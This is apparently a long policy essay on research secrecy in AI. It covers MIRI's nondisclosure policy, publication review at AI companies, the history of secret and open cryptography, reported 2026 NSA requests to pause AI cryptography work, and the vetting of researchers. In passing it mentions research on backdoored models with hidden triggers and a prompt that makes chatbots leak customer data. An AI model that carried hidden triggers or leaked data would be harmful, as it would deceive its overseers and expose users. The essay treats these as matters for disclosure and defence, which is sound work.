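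The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, and MIRI agreed that his work would be public by default because he thought AI safety needed collaboration across many institutions. He still intended to check each result for possible harm. His 2020 publications included a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which MIRI listed among its public work for the year.

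Some of the predicted drawbacks were modest at first. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire around ten researchers in two years, and by late 2019 it had added eight and signed up a ninth. Donors also kept giving, and MIRI reported about $6.4 million in support for 2020, more than two-thirds of it from one funder, Open Philanthropy. A young organisation without established backers might have struggled more.

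In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because progress had been slow, though he didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some of the staff left. Most of MIRI's other research also remained nondisclosed by default, although MIRI published some mathematical work on agents and on reasoning under uncertainty.

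The outcome is evidence against the prediction that work would go significantly faster, but it doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory earlier. But few people had used MIRI's published theories, and the problem may have been too hard. Since most of the work is still unpublished, outsiders can't examine it to find out, and the field has learned much less from the experiment than Clark hoped.

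By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought safety research was progressing too slowly and had found governments and the public more receptive than it expected. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) refers to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" of 2021 and 2022, and announces new papers, a book and plans to hire communications staff. An organisation that wants to persuade governments has to publish its arguments, even if it withholds its technical results.

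### What AI companies publish now

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a company that has tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

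A six-month embargo is long in this field. If an organisation withholds a technique that halves the computing power needed, a rival could make up the difference by other means in under four months, based on Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of progress.

Former employees also said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing such findings protects a company's reputation or its relations with a rival, but deprives users of evidence about the products. DeepMind responded that the changes tell researchers early what they will be able to publish, and that it still releases hundreds of papers a year, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. Both accounts can be true, because the number of papers released reveals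 little about which ones were withheld. DeepMind reviews models separately from papers, and Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, quoted by Axios, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. The company still publishes selectively. Besides its pretraining record, it released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025, but did not release their training data.

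Anthropic decides what to publish by subject. In 2023 it said that it generally does not publish work aimed at making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress, but it does publish safety research. For example, its paper on models with hidden triggers describes the method in enough detail for others to build such models and test defences. The boundary is hard to draw when evidence about safety also contains evidence about capability, a difficulty Anthropic faced with METR's assessment in October 2026.

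Meta was for some years the main American advocate of open weights, and it released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Three months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Releasing weights and publishing methods are separate decisions, since a company can release a model's weights while keeping its training methods secret.

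Chinese companies have often published both the weights of their models and technical reports on how they built them. DeepSeek did so for V3 and R1, and the R1 paper includes a section on failed approaches, which many American companies would keep secret. DeepSeek did not release its training data. Alibaba and Moonshot AI also published weights and technical reports in 2025, although Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model that year. Openness attracts users and researchers, and a company that is trying to catch up has less of a lead to lose by it.

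### A workable review procedure

A review procedure has to clear many harmless papers quickly and leave time for the few difficult ones. Partnership on AI warns that a slow process holds up research and tempts people to avoid review, and suggests a fast route for low-risk work. Discussion of what to publish should begin when a project starts. Otherwise a team may find out halfway through that its grant requires it to publish everything, or that its employer forbids publication.

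The following arrangement would suit an organisation of a few hundred people. Its 30-day limit is based on the time American agencies have to decide whether to classify a contractor's result. The other limits are rules of thumb.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | One trained reviewer from outside the author's team | 3 working days | The author may publish |
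| Full review | A researcher in the field, a security specialist and someone who studies misuse | 30 days | The case goes to appeal |
| Appeal | A senior scientist with no part in the first decision, advised by an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement | 14 days | The head of the organisation decides within a week |
| Renewal of a hold | The full-review panel | Every 6 months | The hold ends |

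Some organisations will find automatic release too risky, because nobody can take a paper back. They can send late cases to a more senior person instead. Letting late cases wait is the worst choice, as the backlog at the American classification appeals panel shows.

Reviewers need a short list of questions. These combine the ones in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework with those that Partnership on AI suggests to researchers:

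- Would the release consist of an idea, code, data, model weights or a finished tool?
- Who could do harm with it, what else would they need, and could they already get it elsewhere?
- Does a defence exist, who would have to adopt it, and can the authors warn them first?
- What would honest outsiders do with the result?
- In a year's time, why might the organisation regret publishing, and why might it regret keeping silent?
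- How soon is somebody else likely to find the same thing?

The two sources disagree about the last question. Partnership on AI includes it, but Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out the argument that another researcher will soon publish anyway, because if every group reasons that way, everyone publishes. They would rather researchers asked what decision they want the whole field to make. A reasonable compromise is to use the likely date of rediscovery to decide how long to delay publication, but never as a sufficient reason to publish something harmful.

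Reviewers can also choose an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can delay a paper until a fixed date or until a defence is ready, release a small model before a large one, or give the work only to researchers who apply for it. They can publish an idea without the code, or let people use a model through a website without downloading it. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes several companies' chatbots leak customer data, the companies can fix the problem, so the researcher should warn them and publish a few weeks later. If the researcher instead finds a way to halve the cost of training, there is no fix to wait for. The panel would have to weigh the organisation's lead and the risk of making dangerous models cheaper against the benefit of making useful ones cheaper.

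Each decision to withhold research needs a written reason, and commercial reasons need their own category. Partnership on AI foresees a company protecting its intellectual property and calling this social responsibility. Separate categories make this harder, and they let business managers argue for keeping a trade secret without voting on whether research is dangerous. The organisation should also rule out embarrassment as a reason, as American classification law does. Under such a rule, DeepMind could not have held back a paper merely because it made Google's models look weak.

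Authors whose work is on hold still need credit. Partnership on AI suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the paper, but once the authors release it, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they had the same text on the earlier date. The hash doesn't show that the results are right. Partnership on AI also suggests that authors submit a paper to a conference for review and ask for a delay in publication if it is accepted. This suits dangerous research better than trade secrets, because reviewers in machine learning may well work for a competitor.

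### How information gets around a review

Publication review covers the texts that authors submit, but outsiders learn much from other sources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require review of papers, blog posts and social media only from ISL4, the second-highest of their security levels. Since talks and casual conversation were among their experts' main worries, an organisation well below that level would benefit from light review.

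Hints are the hardest leak to control, because each can look harmless. Even marketing material can reveal an insight, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough to help a competitor. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, along with its method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same approach, but after o1 every competitor knew that it worked. Partial publication carries a similar risk, since a capable student may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A reviewer should therefore read a new paper alongside what the organisation has already released.

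Job adverts reveal an organisation's plans because they have to attract the right specialists. When MIRI announced its secrecy policy, it also appealed for software engineers. It withheld the technical details of its new research but said the team was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It also said the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about the code in terms of type theory. MIRI evidently considered this information safe to share, and it was too vague to copy. A company that advertises for an expert in one unusual training method reveals more to its rivals. Recruiters can describe general skills in public and discuss the project in a later interview.

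Talks are risky mainly because of the questions afterwards. A reviewer can approve the slides but not an answer the speaker improvises, and researchers don't always know which details their employer wants to protect. Before a talk, the speaker and a reviewer can agree on which subjects are off limits and practise a polite refusal. Drafts are also risky because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, conference submissions and grant applications may describe an insight and be stored less securely than the original code.

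Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject gives its competitors the same kind of clue, which it can avoid by continuing to release harmless work in the area. Similarly, if a company's staff deny false rumours but decline to comment on true ones, a journalist can soon tell them apart. American intelligence agencies have long replied that they can "neither confirm nor deny" such claims, but this protects a secret only if staff give the same reply when the rumour is false.

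## Government control over results in cryptography

Cryptographers design codes and try to break them. Intelligence agencies did most of this work until the 1970s, when university researchers began solving the same problems in the open. Cryptography is one of the few fields in which historians can compare who found a result first, how long it stayed secret and who benefited. AI companies recently began doing this research too, and in autumn 2026 the US government reportedly asked three of them to stop.

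### One discovery made twice

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wondered whether they could do without one. He had read a wartime American report about a telephone scheme in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so an eavesdropper hears only noise. In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal report showing that encryption without a shared secret was possible in principle, but he had no practical method.

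Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973, within weeks of joining GCHQ. He worked it out one evening at home, where the agency's rules forbade him to write down secret work, so he had to remember it until morning. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard.

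In a toy version, the recipient picks the primes 3 and 5 and announces their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, which is 8. The recipient can use the primes to calculate that the decoding power is 3. Since 8³ is 512, and 512 divided by 15 leaves a remainder of 2, the recipient recovers the original number. An eavesdropper who could not split 15 into its factors would not know which power to use. Real systems use products hundreds of digits long.

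Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, tried and failed to find a flaw in Cocks's method, but in the process he discovered a different method that lets two people agree on a secret key while others listen to everything they send. He put off writing up the simplest version until August 1976, partly because he had no proof that it was secure and had come to doubt the whole idea.

GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the work but made little use of it. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until December 1997, about three weeks after Ellis died.

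By then the method was widely used outside GCHQ, where it was known as public-key cryptography. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in 1976, with the same key-agreement method as Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had been working on the problem independently. Diffie and Hellman also described digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message, a use that the GCHQ papers had not described. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a more general form of Cocks's method, now known as RSA after their initials. Web browsers were using RSA to protect card payments by the mid-1990s.

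The table compares these discoveries with another from the same period, differential cryptanalysis, which is a way to work out a key by studying how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. IBM discovered it while designing the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), strengthened the design against it and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request.

| Result | Found in secret | Found in the open | Gap |
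|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption based on prime factors | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, about 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

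These four cases probably make rediscovery look quicker than it usually is, because a secret that nobody has rediscovered or declassified can't appear in the table. The cases also differ in who gained from the secrecy. IBM's strengthened design protected users of DES against differential cryptanalysis, and would have done so even if the attack had been public. Because the attack was kept secret, some designers elsewhere published ciphers that it could break, which helped any agency that knew about it. GCHQ's secrecy protected very little, since the discovery was a way to make codes and Britain was hardly using it.

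### Secrecy orders, voluntary review and export rules

American officials had several legal powers they could try against open cryptography. One was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, for a year at a time. Inventors who disobey can be imprisoned for up to two years. Unlike classification, the order can bind a privately funded inventor who has never worked for the government.

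In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on a group of private inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had built a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within the year. In 1987 the patent office imposed an order, at the US Army's request, on Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute. They had invented a way for someone to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it, and had already lectured on it abroad. The government soon withdrew that order too.

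The NSA also worried about papers, which researchers could publish without applying for a patent. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society, warning that its members might break arms-export law by presenting cryptography at an international conference. He said he was writing as a private citizen. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the matter. Stanford's lawyers were less sure that they could protect students than that they could protect a professor, so Hellman presented his students' results himself.

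The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then opened talks with the universities. A study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would damage the field. In practice, the arrangement let nearly all open cryptography research be published, and it placed no limits on what researchers could study.

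Voluntary restraint worked least well when many people already had the text. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by its employee Merkle. Outside reviewers already had a copy, and one of them passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

Export controls had a much wider effect. Until the end of 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and from 1992 companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough to try them all. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, did so in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence to publish the code of a cipher he had written. Judges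 agreed that source code was protected speech, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the appeals court had finished with the case.

The weakened software remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers discovered the FREAK attack, which tricked browsers into using the old export-strength keys that many websites still accepted. A restriction aimed at foreigners had left Americans vulnerable.

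### The lattice papers

AI companies now test whether their models can find weaknesses in encryption. Two sets of findings became public in autumn 2026, and press coverage often treated them as one. Anthropic published the first in full. The second concerns systems in use today, and the companies have kept the details secret.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by an unreleased model. Lattice systems are the leading replacement for most current public-key systems, which a large quantum computer would break if one were built. A common version hides a secret list of numbers in a long set of equations, each slightly wrong. A student could solve the equations without the errors, but no one knows a fast way to solve them with the errors and hundreds of unknowns. In structured versions, the numbers in the equations repeat in a regular pattern, which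 makes keys shorter but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits it. The number of steps grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured block. If the multiple were exactly one, with logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An attack that needed 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The algorithm therefore needs far fewer steps for large *n*, but it also has a very large fixed overhead that this comparison leaves out.

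The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two current US lattice standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already far from practical. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and use more blocks for higher security, so an attack that gains its advantage as *n* grows doesn't directly threaten them. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon, and advised users to continue moving to the new standards at the highest security level their systems can support. It also wanted standards bodies to approve alternatives built on different mathematics. The other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

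Anthropic had given several members of the panel the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then revealed the title before publication by using two AI models to generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash. Such a hash is safe for a whole manuscript, which nobody could guess word for word, but anyone hashing a short text needs to add a long random string to it first.

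Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, saw no immediate danger in the result and couldn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once rumours started. But the two weeks gave the panel time to publish its assessment alongside the papers, so readers who saw that AI had attacked "post-quantum" encryption could also learn that the standards had survived.

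### The undisclosed weaknesses and the reported pauses

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It attributed the urgency partly to AI companies' discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to the text reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, a later family of public-key methods. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said there was no immediate threat.

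Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the outline in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were restricting their models, including those staff use internally, so that the models would not help develop new attacks. The findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

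The statement did not mention a pause, and the report of one comes from unnamed people. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration then asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, and it was unclear whether all of them paused.

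Reuters reported on 6 December that, according to two sources, all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one source dated Anthropic's pause to October. The sources also described proposed rules that the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would have to limit what customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant to make these proposals binding, or who would enforce them.

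The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people (quoted in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency thus denied the general charge, but its reply doesn't settle whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, because an agency could ask for a halt in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology overall. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request.

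| Claim | Who stands behind it by name | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI, the NSA and British officials | Which systems, and how serious the weaknesses are |
| The government helped decide what to disclose and when | Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether it could overrule them |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused research | Nobody; Reuters and Axios cite unnamed people | How much work stopped, and until when |
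| The NSA proposed clearances and a first look | Nobody; Reuters cites two unnamed people | Legal basis, scope and enforcement |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to commenting on the record. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work and who sees the results. His remarks are consistent with the reports of a pause but do not confirm them.

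The proposals would go well beyond the 1981 system, under which the NSA asked authors to show it their finished papers. A clearance rule would determine who may do the research. It would also need a legal basis. The ordinary classification rules don't cover a company's private research, and a secrecy order requires a patent application, which a company can choose not to file. Export law could stop a company from sharing unpublished techniques with foreign staff, but it has never required clearances for mathematics. The remaining options are contracts, voluntary agreements or a new law. A company that depends on the government for contracts or goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

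### How much time secrecy can buy

The best argument for control is that replacing encryption takes time, and once an attack is public, everyone who has not yet switched is exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their encryption several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Hospitals, banks and makers of industrial equipment will probably be slower. In 2004 Chinese researchers publicly broke MD5, a function then widely used in digital signatures. Eight years later, the spying program Flame could still exploit MD5 to pass as genuine Microsoft software.

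A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps show what a delay can protect. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the system and *z* the years until an enemy can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the enemy will be able to read some messages that should still be secret. A signature on a software update has an *x* close to zero, because a forger gains nothing from breaking it after the system has been replaced. Six months of secrecy could therefore be enough to protect signatures at a company that replaces its system within that time. A medical record might need to stay secret for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no realistic delay will protect what they have stored.

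The length of the delay depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weakness. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that lag applied to cryptography, a discovery made by the end of September would be within reach of Chinese models by the end of December, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving. The true gap could be longer, because general ability is only a rough guide to success on one mathematical problem and a rival has to choose to use computing power on it. It could also be shorter, because rivals now know there is a weakness to find. The joint statement is some evidence of quick rediscovery, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they did not say whether these were the same.

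The same source said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed, that would be about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. Geo News also quoted Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, who called the effort doomed because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." GCHQ's experience supports his view over a period of years. But a temporary lead can still be useful to a defender who needs only months, as long as people use it to change their systems.

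Much of the argument for withholding a method doesn't apply to halting research. System owners can install an existing replacement without knowing how an attack works. Google and the software organisation Mozilla accelerated their own plans within days of the NSA's warning, although no details had been published. A halt adds some protection against theft, because spies can't steal a result that nobody has produced. But if they stole the model, they could use it to work on the same problem. Preventing that requires the ordinary protection of weights, whether or not the company halts its own research.

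### What outside checking is worth

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, defended careful disclosure but opposed slowing discovery itself in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argued that people can trust a system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products of a kind that usually depends on structured lattices, so she has a commercial interest in reassuring people about the lattice attack, though less obviously in how governments handle secrets. Leading companies and independent specialists took the same side, expecting research controls to hurt national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

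Open checking has a good record of finding flaws. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack on SIKE, a candidate for the new US standards that had survived years of review. The attack broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, before anyone depended on SIKE. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories examined the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a secret NSA design that was supposed to let police recover the keys. He found that users could defeat the key-recovery feature. Inside GCHQ, by contrast, Williamson could consult only a handful of colleagues about whether his method was secure.

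Checking replacement systems is especially important during a rushed migration. The world is moving to lattice systems because RSA and its relatives may fail, and it would be disastrous to discover afterwards that the replacement was weaker. A pause on all cryptography research would stop work like Anthropic's lattice papers, which improved an attack on one family of systems and gave people more reason to trust another. CIRG asked AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. This information about failed attacks helps defenders choose a replacement, and it helps attackers much less than a working method would.

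It is also hard to decide which results count as cryptography. The panel mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices that draw on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. A rule that covered only code-breaking would have missed the refutation, while one that covered every result of this kind would include much of theoretical computer science.

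A clearance requirement would exclude many of the people best able to check cryptographic results. The United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens, but Biham and Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in Israel, and Castryck and Decru broke SIKE in Belgium. According to one of Reuters' sources, some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

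The value of a first look would depend on what the NSA did with it, since the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Its handling of DES helped defenders against differential cryptanalysis, but the agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the attack code, known as EternalBlue. Criminals and states then used the code, most famously in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. A first look would be safer if the NSA had a fixed deadline for telling whoever can repair the system, and if someone outside the agency decided on any extension.

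A company that is asked to pause can request similar limits. It could offer to stop developing attacks on systems now in use, keep testing the replacements, and brief a few outside cryptographers under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic did for two weeks in November. It should also ask for an end date tied to the migration, because the people who asked for the pause would otherwise have little reason to end it.

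## Recruiting and vetting researchers

Under the rules the NSA reportedly proposed for cryptography, the government would decide who may do sensitive research. In the rest of AI, employers make that decision, and they have often relied on people they already know. Employers look mainly for talent and shared interests, whereas a government investigator looks for reasons a person might betray a secret.

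### Hiring through people you know

In 2018, MIRI described its informal recruiting methods in a post that both appealed for engineers and explained its nondisclosure policy. It invited interested readers to chat with Buck Shlegeris, a computer scientist who helped with recruiting, or to contact anyone else they knew on the staff. Readers could also put themselves or a friend forward for workshops on AI risk, which lasted four and a half days. MIRI ran these with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation whose president sat on MIRI's board. The workshops were open only to people whom Shlegeris "arbitrarily" judged to be probably good enough for a technical job at MIRI. Mathematically minded students could come as interns or summer fellows, and MIRI had taken six interns and 30 fellows that summer. Readers could also apply directly for a job, an option MIRI listed last.

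MIRI did not ask for a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. It warned that many people found its outlook strange at first, and suggested that those who might come to share it read its staff's writing, attend workshops or spend time with people in or near the organisation.

Other groups meet future colleagues before they have a vacancy. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety, pairs participants with an experienced researcher for a project of several months. EleutherAI, which released some of the first large open language models, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. On the forum LessWrong, an employer can read years of a candidate's arguments and see how the candidate responds to being proved wrong.

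These channels provide good evidence of ability, because several days of joint work reveal more than an hour-long interview does. Referred employees also seem to stay longer. Economists who studied nine large American companies found that referred workers were less likely to quit and, on most measures, about as productive as other workers.

Nobody at a workshop checks a participant's identity, debts or reasons for leaving their last job, or asks whether a foreign government could threaten their parents. Personal recommendations can also look more independent than they are. If three employees met a candidate at the same party, their endorsements may all rest on that one meeting. People also tend to recommend others like themselves, so a group that hires through recommendations can miss strong candidates who live elsewhere or don't share its tastes.

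A patient spy with real research ability could get through such a process by writing thoughtful forum posts and making friends. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent, because an employer that can't test people through joint work has to rely more on whether the staff like them.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, AI researchers' colleagues may also be their housemates, former partners or closest friends. A manager may hesitate to report a friend's odd behaviour, and a junior employee who complains about a popular colleague may risk losing a home and a social life as well as a job. Rejected candidates still go to the same parties as staff, where they may hear about the work. An organisation can keep recruiting through informal channels but ask staff to declare close relationships, and have someone who isn't close to the candidate make the final decision.

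### How a security clearance works

An applicant for an American security clearance needs an agency, or a company with classified work, to sponsor them for a job that requires one. They then fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages, and lying on it is a crime. They list their homes, jobs and schools over the previous ten years, with people who can confirm them. They also report relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health conditions.

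Investigators check an applicant's answers against police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours, colleagues and former spouses. Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, add a polygraph test, in which an examiner asks questions while a machine records the applicant's breathing, pulse and sweating.

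An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. Debts count because a foreign intelligence service could offer to pay them, as does a brother in a foreign country, because its government could put pressure on him. The adjudicator has to consider the whole person, including how long ago a problem occurred and whether the applicant was honest about it.

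Officials who still have doubts about a person should refuse the clearance. Applicants normally receive written reasons for a refusal and can appeal.

Checks continue after a clearance is granted. Agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. They now rely mainly on automated searches for new arrests, financial trouble and other warning signs. Clearance holders must report personal foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and any contact with a foreign intelligence service. They must also report certain worrying behaviour by colleagues.

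In late 2024, the fastest 90 percent of security clearance cases took an average of about eight months for Top Secret and four and a half for Secret. If a company hires a specialist for their knowledge of current training methods, much of that knowledge could be out of date before the specialist can start.

| What an employer wants to know | Informal recruitment | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
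| Can they do the research? | Joint work, public writing, colleagues' opinions | No direct evidence |
| Are they who they say they are? | Mostly friends' word | Records, fingerprints and interviews |
| Could someone bribe or threaten them? | Seldom comes up | Finances, relatives and foreign contacts |
| What do they care about? | Long conversations, often over years | Questions about allegiance and outside activities |
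| Have they changed since joining? | Colleagues' impressions | Automated searches and compulsory reports |

A private employer can copy only part of the government vetting process. It cannot search most government records or learn what intelligence agencies know about an applicant's contacts. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private companies from giving applicants polygraph tests. An employer also needs an applicant's written permission to run a background check through an outside firm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an insider-threat programme starting at ISL3, the middle of their five security levels, and government-standard vetting only at the top two. They warn that companies might need government help with some measures at those two levels, and recommend planning personnel security years ahead.

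### Whom a citizenship rule would exclude

Clearances normally go only to American citizens, although a foreign national with a rare skill can sometimes receive limited access, no higher than Secret, for a specific project. AI research depends heavily on the people this rule excludes. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

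The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace or citizenship, because many of these researchers have since become Americans. Government statistics for 2021, which record birthplace but cover a wider group, show that more than half of the computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Both figures predate the $100,000 fee that the US government introduced for new H-1B work visas in September 2025, so the current share may differ. An AI company that required a clearance for all its research jobs would still lose a large part of its workforce and would have to compete for the remaining researchers with every other company under the same rule.

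### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the US government charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with trying to record conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had put it there two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

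The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. The camera then filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere had shown him near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. The complaint also says he used an office tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

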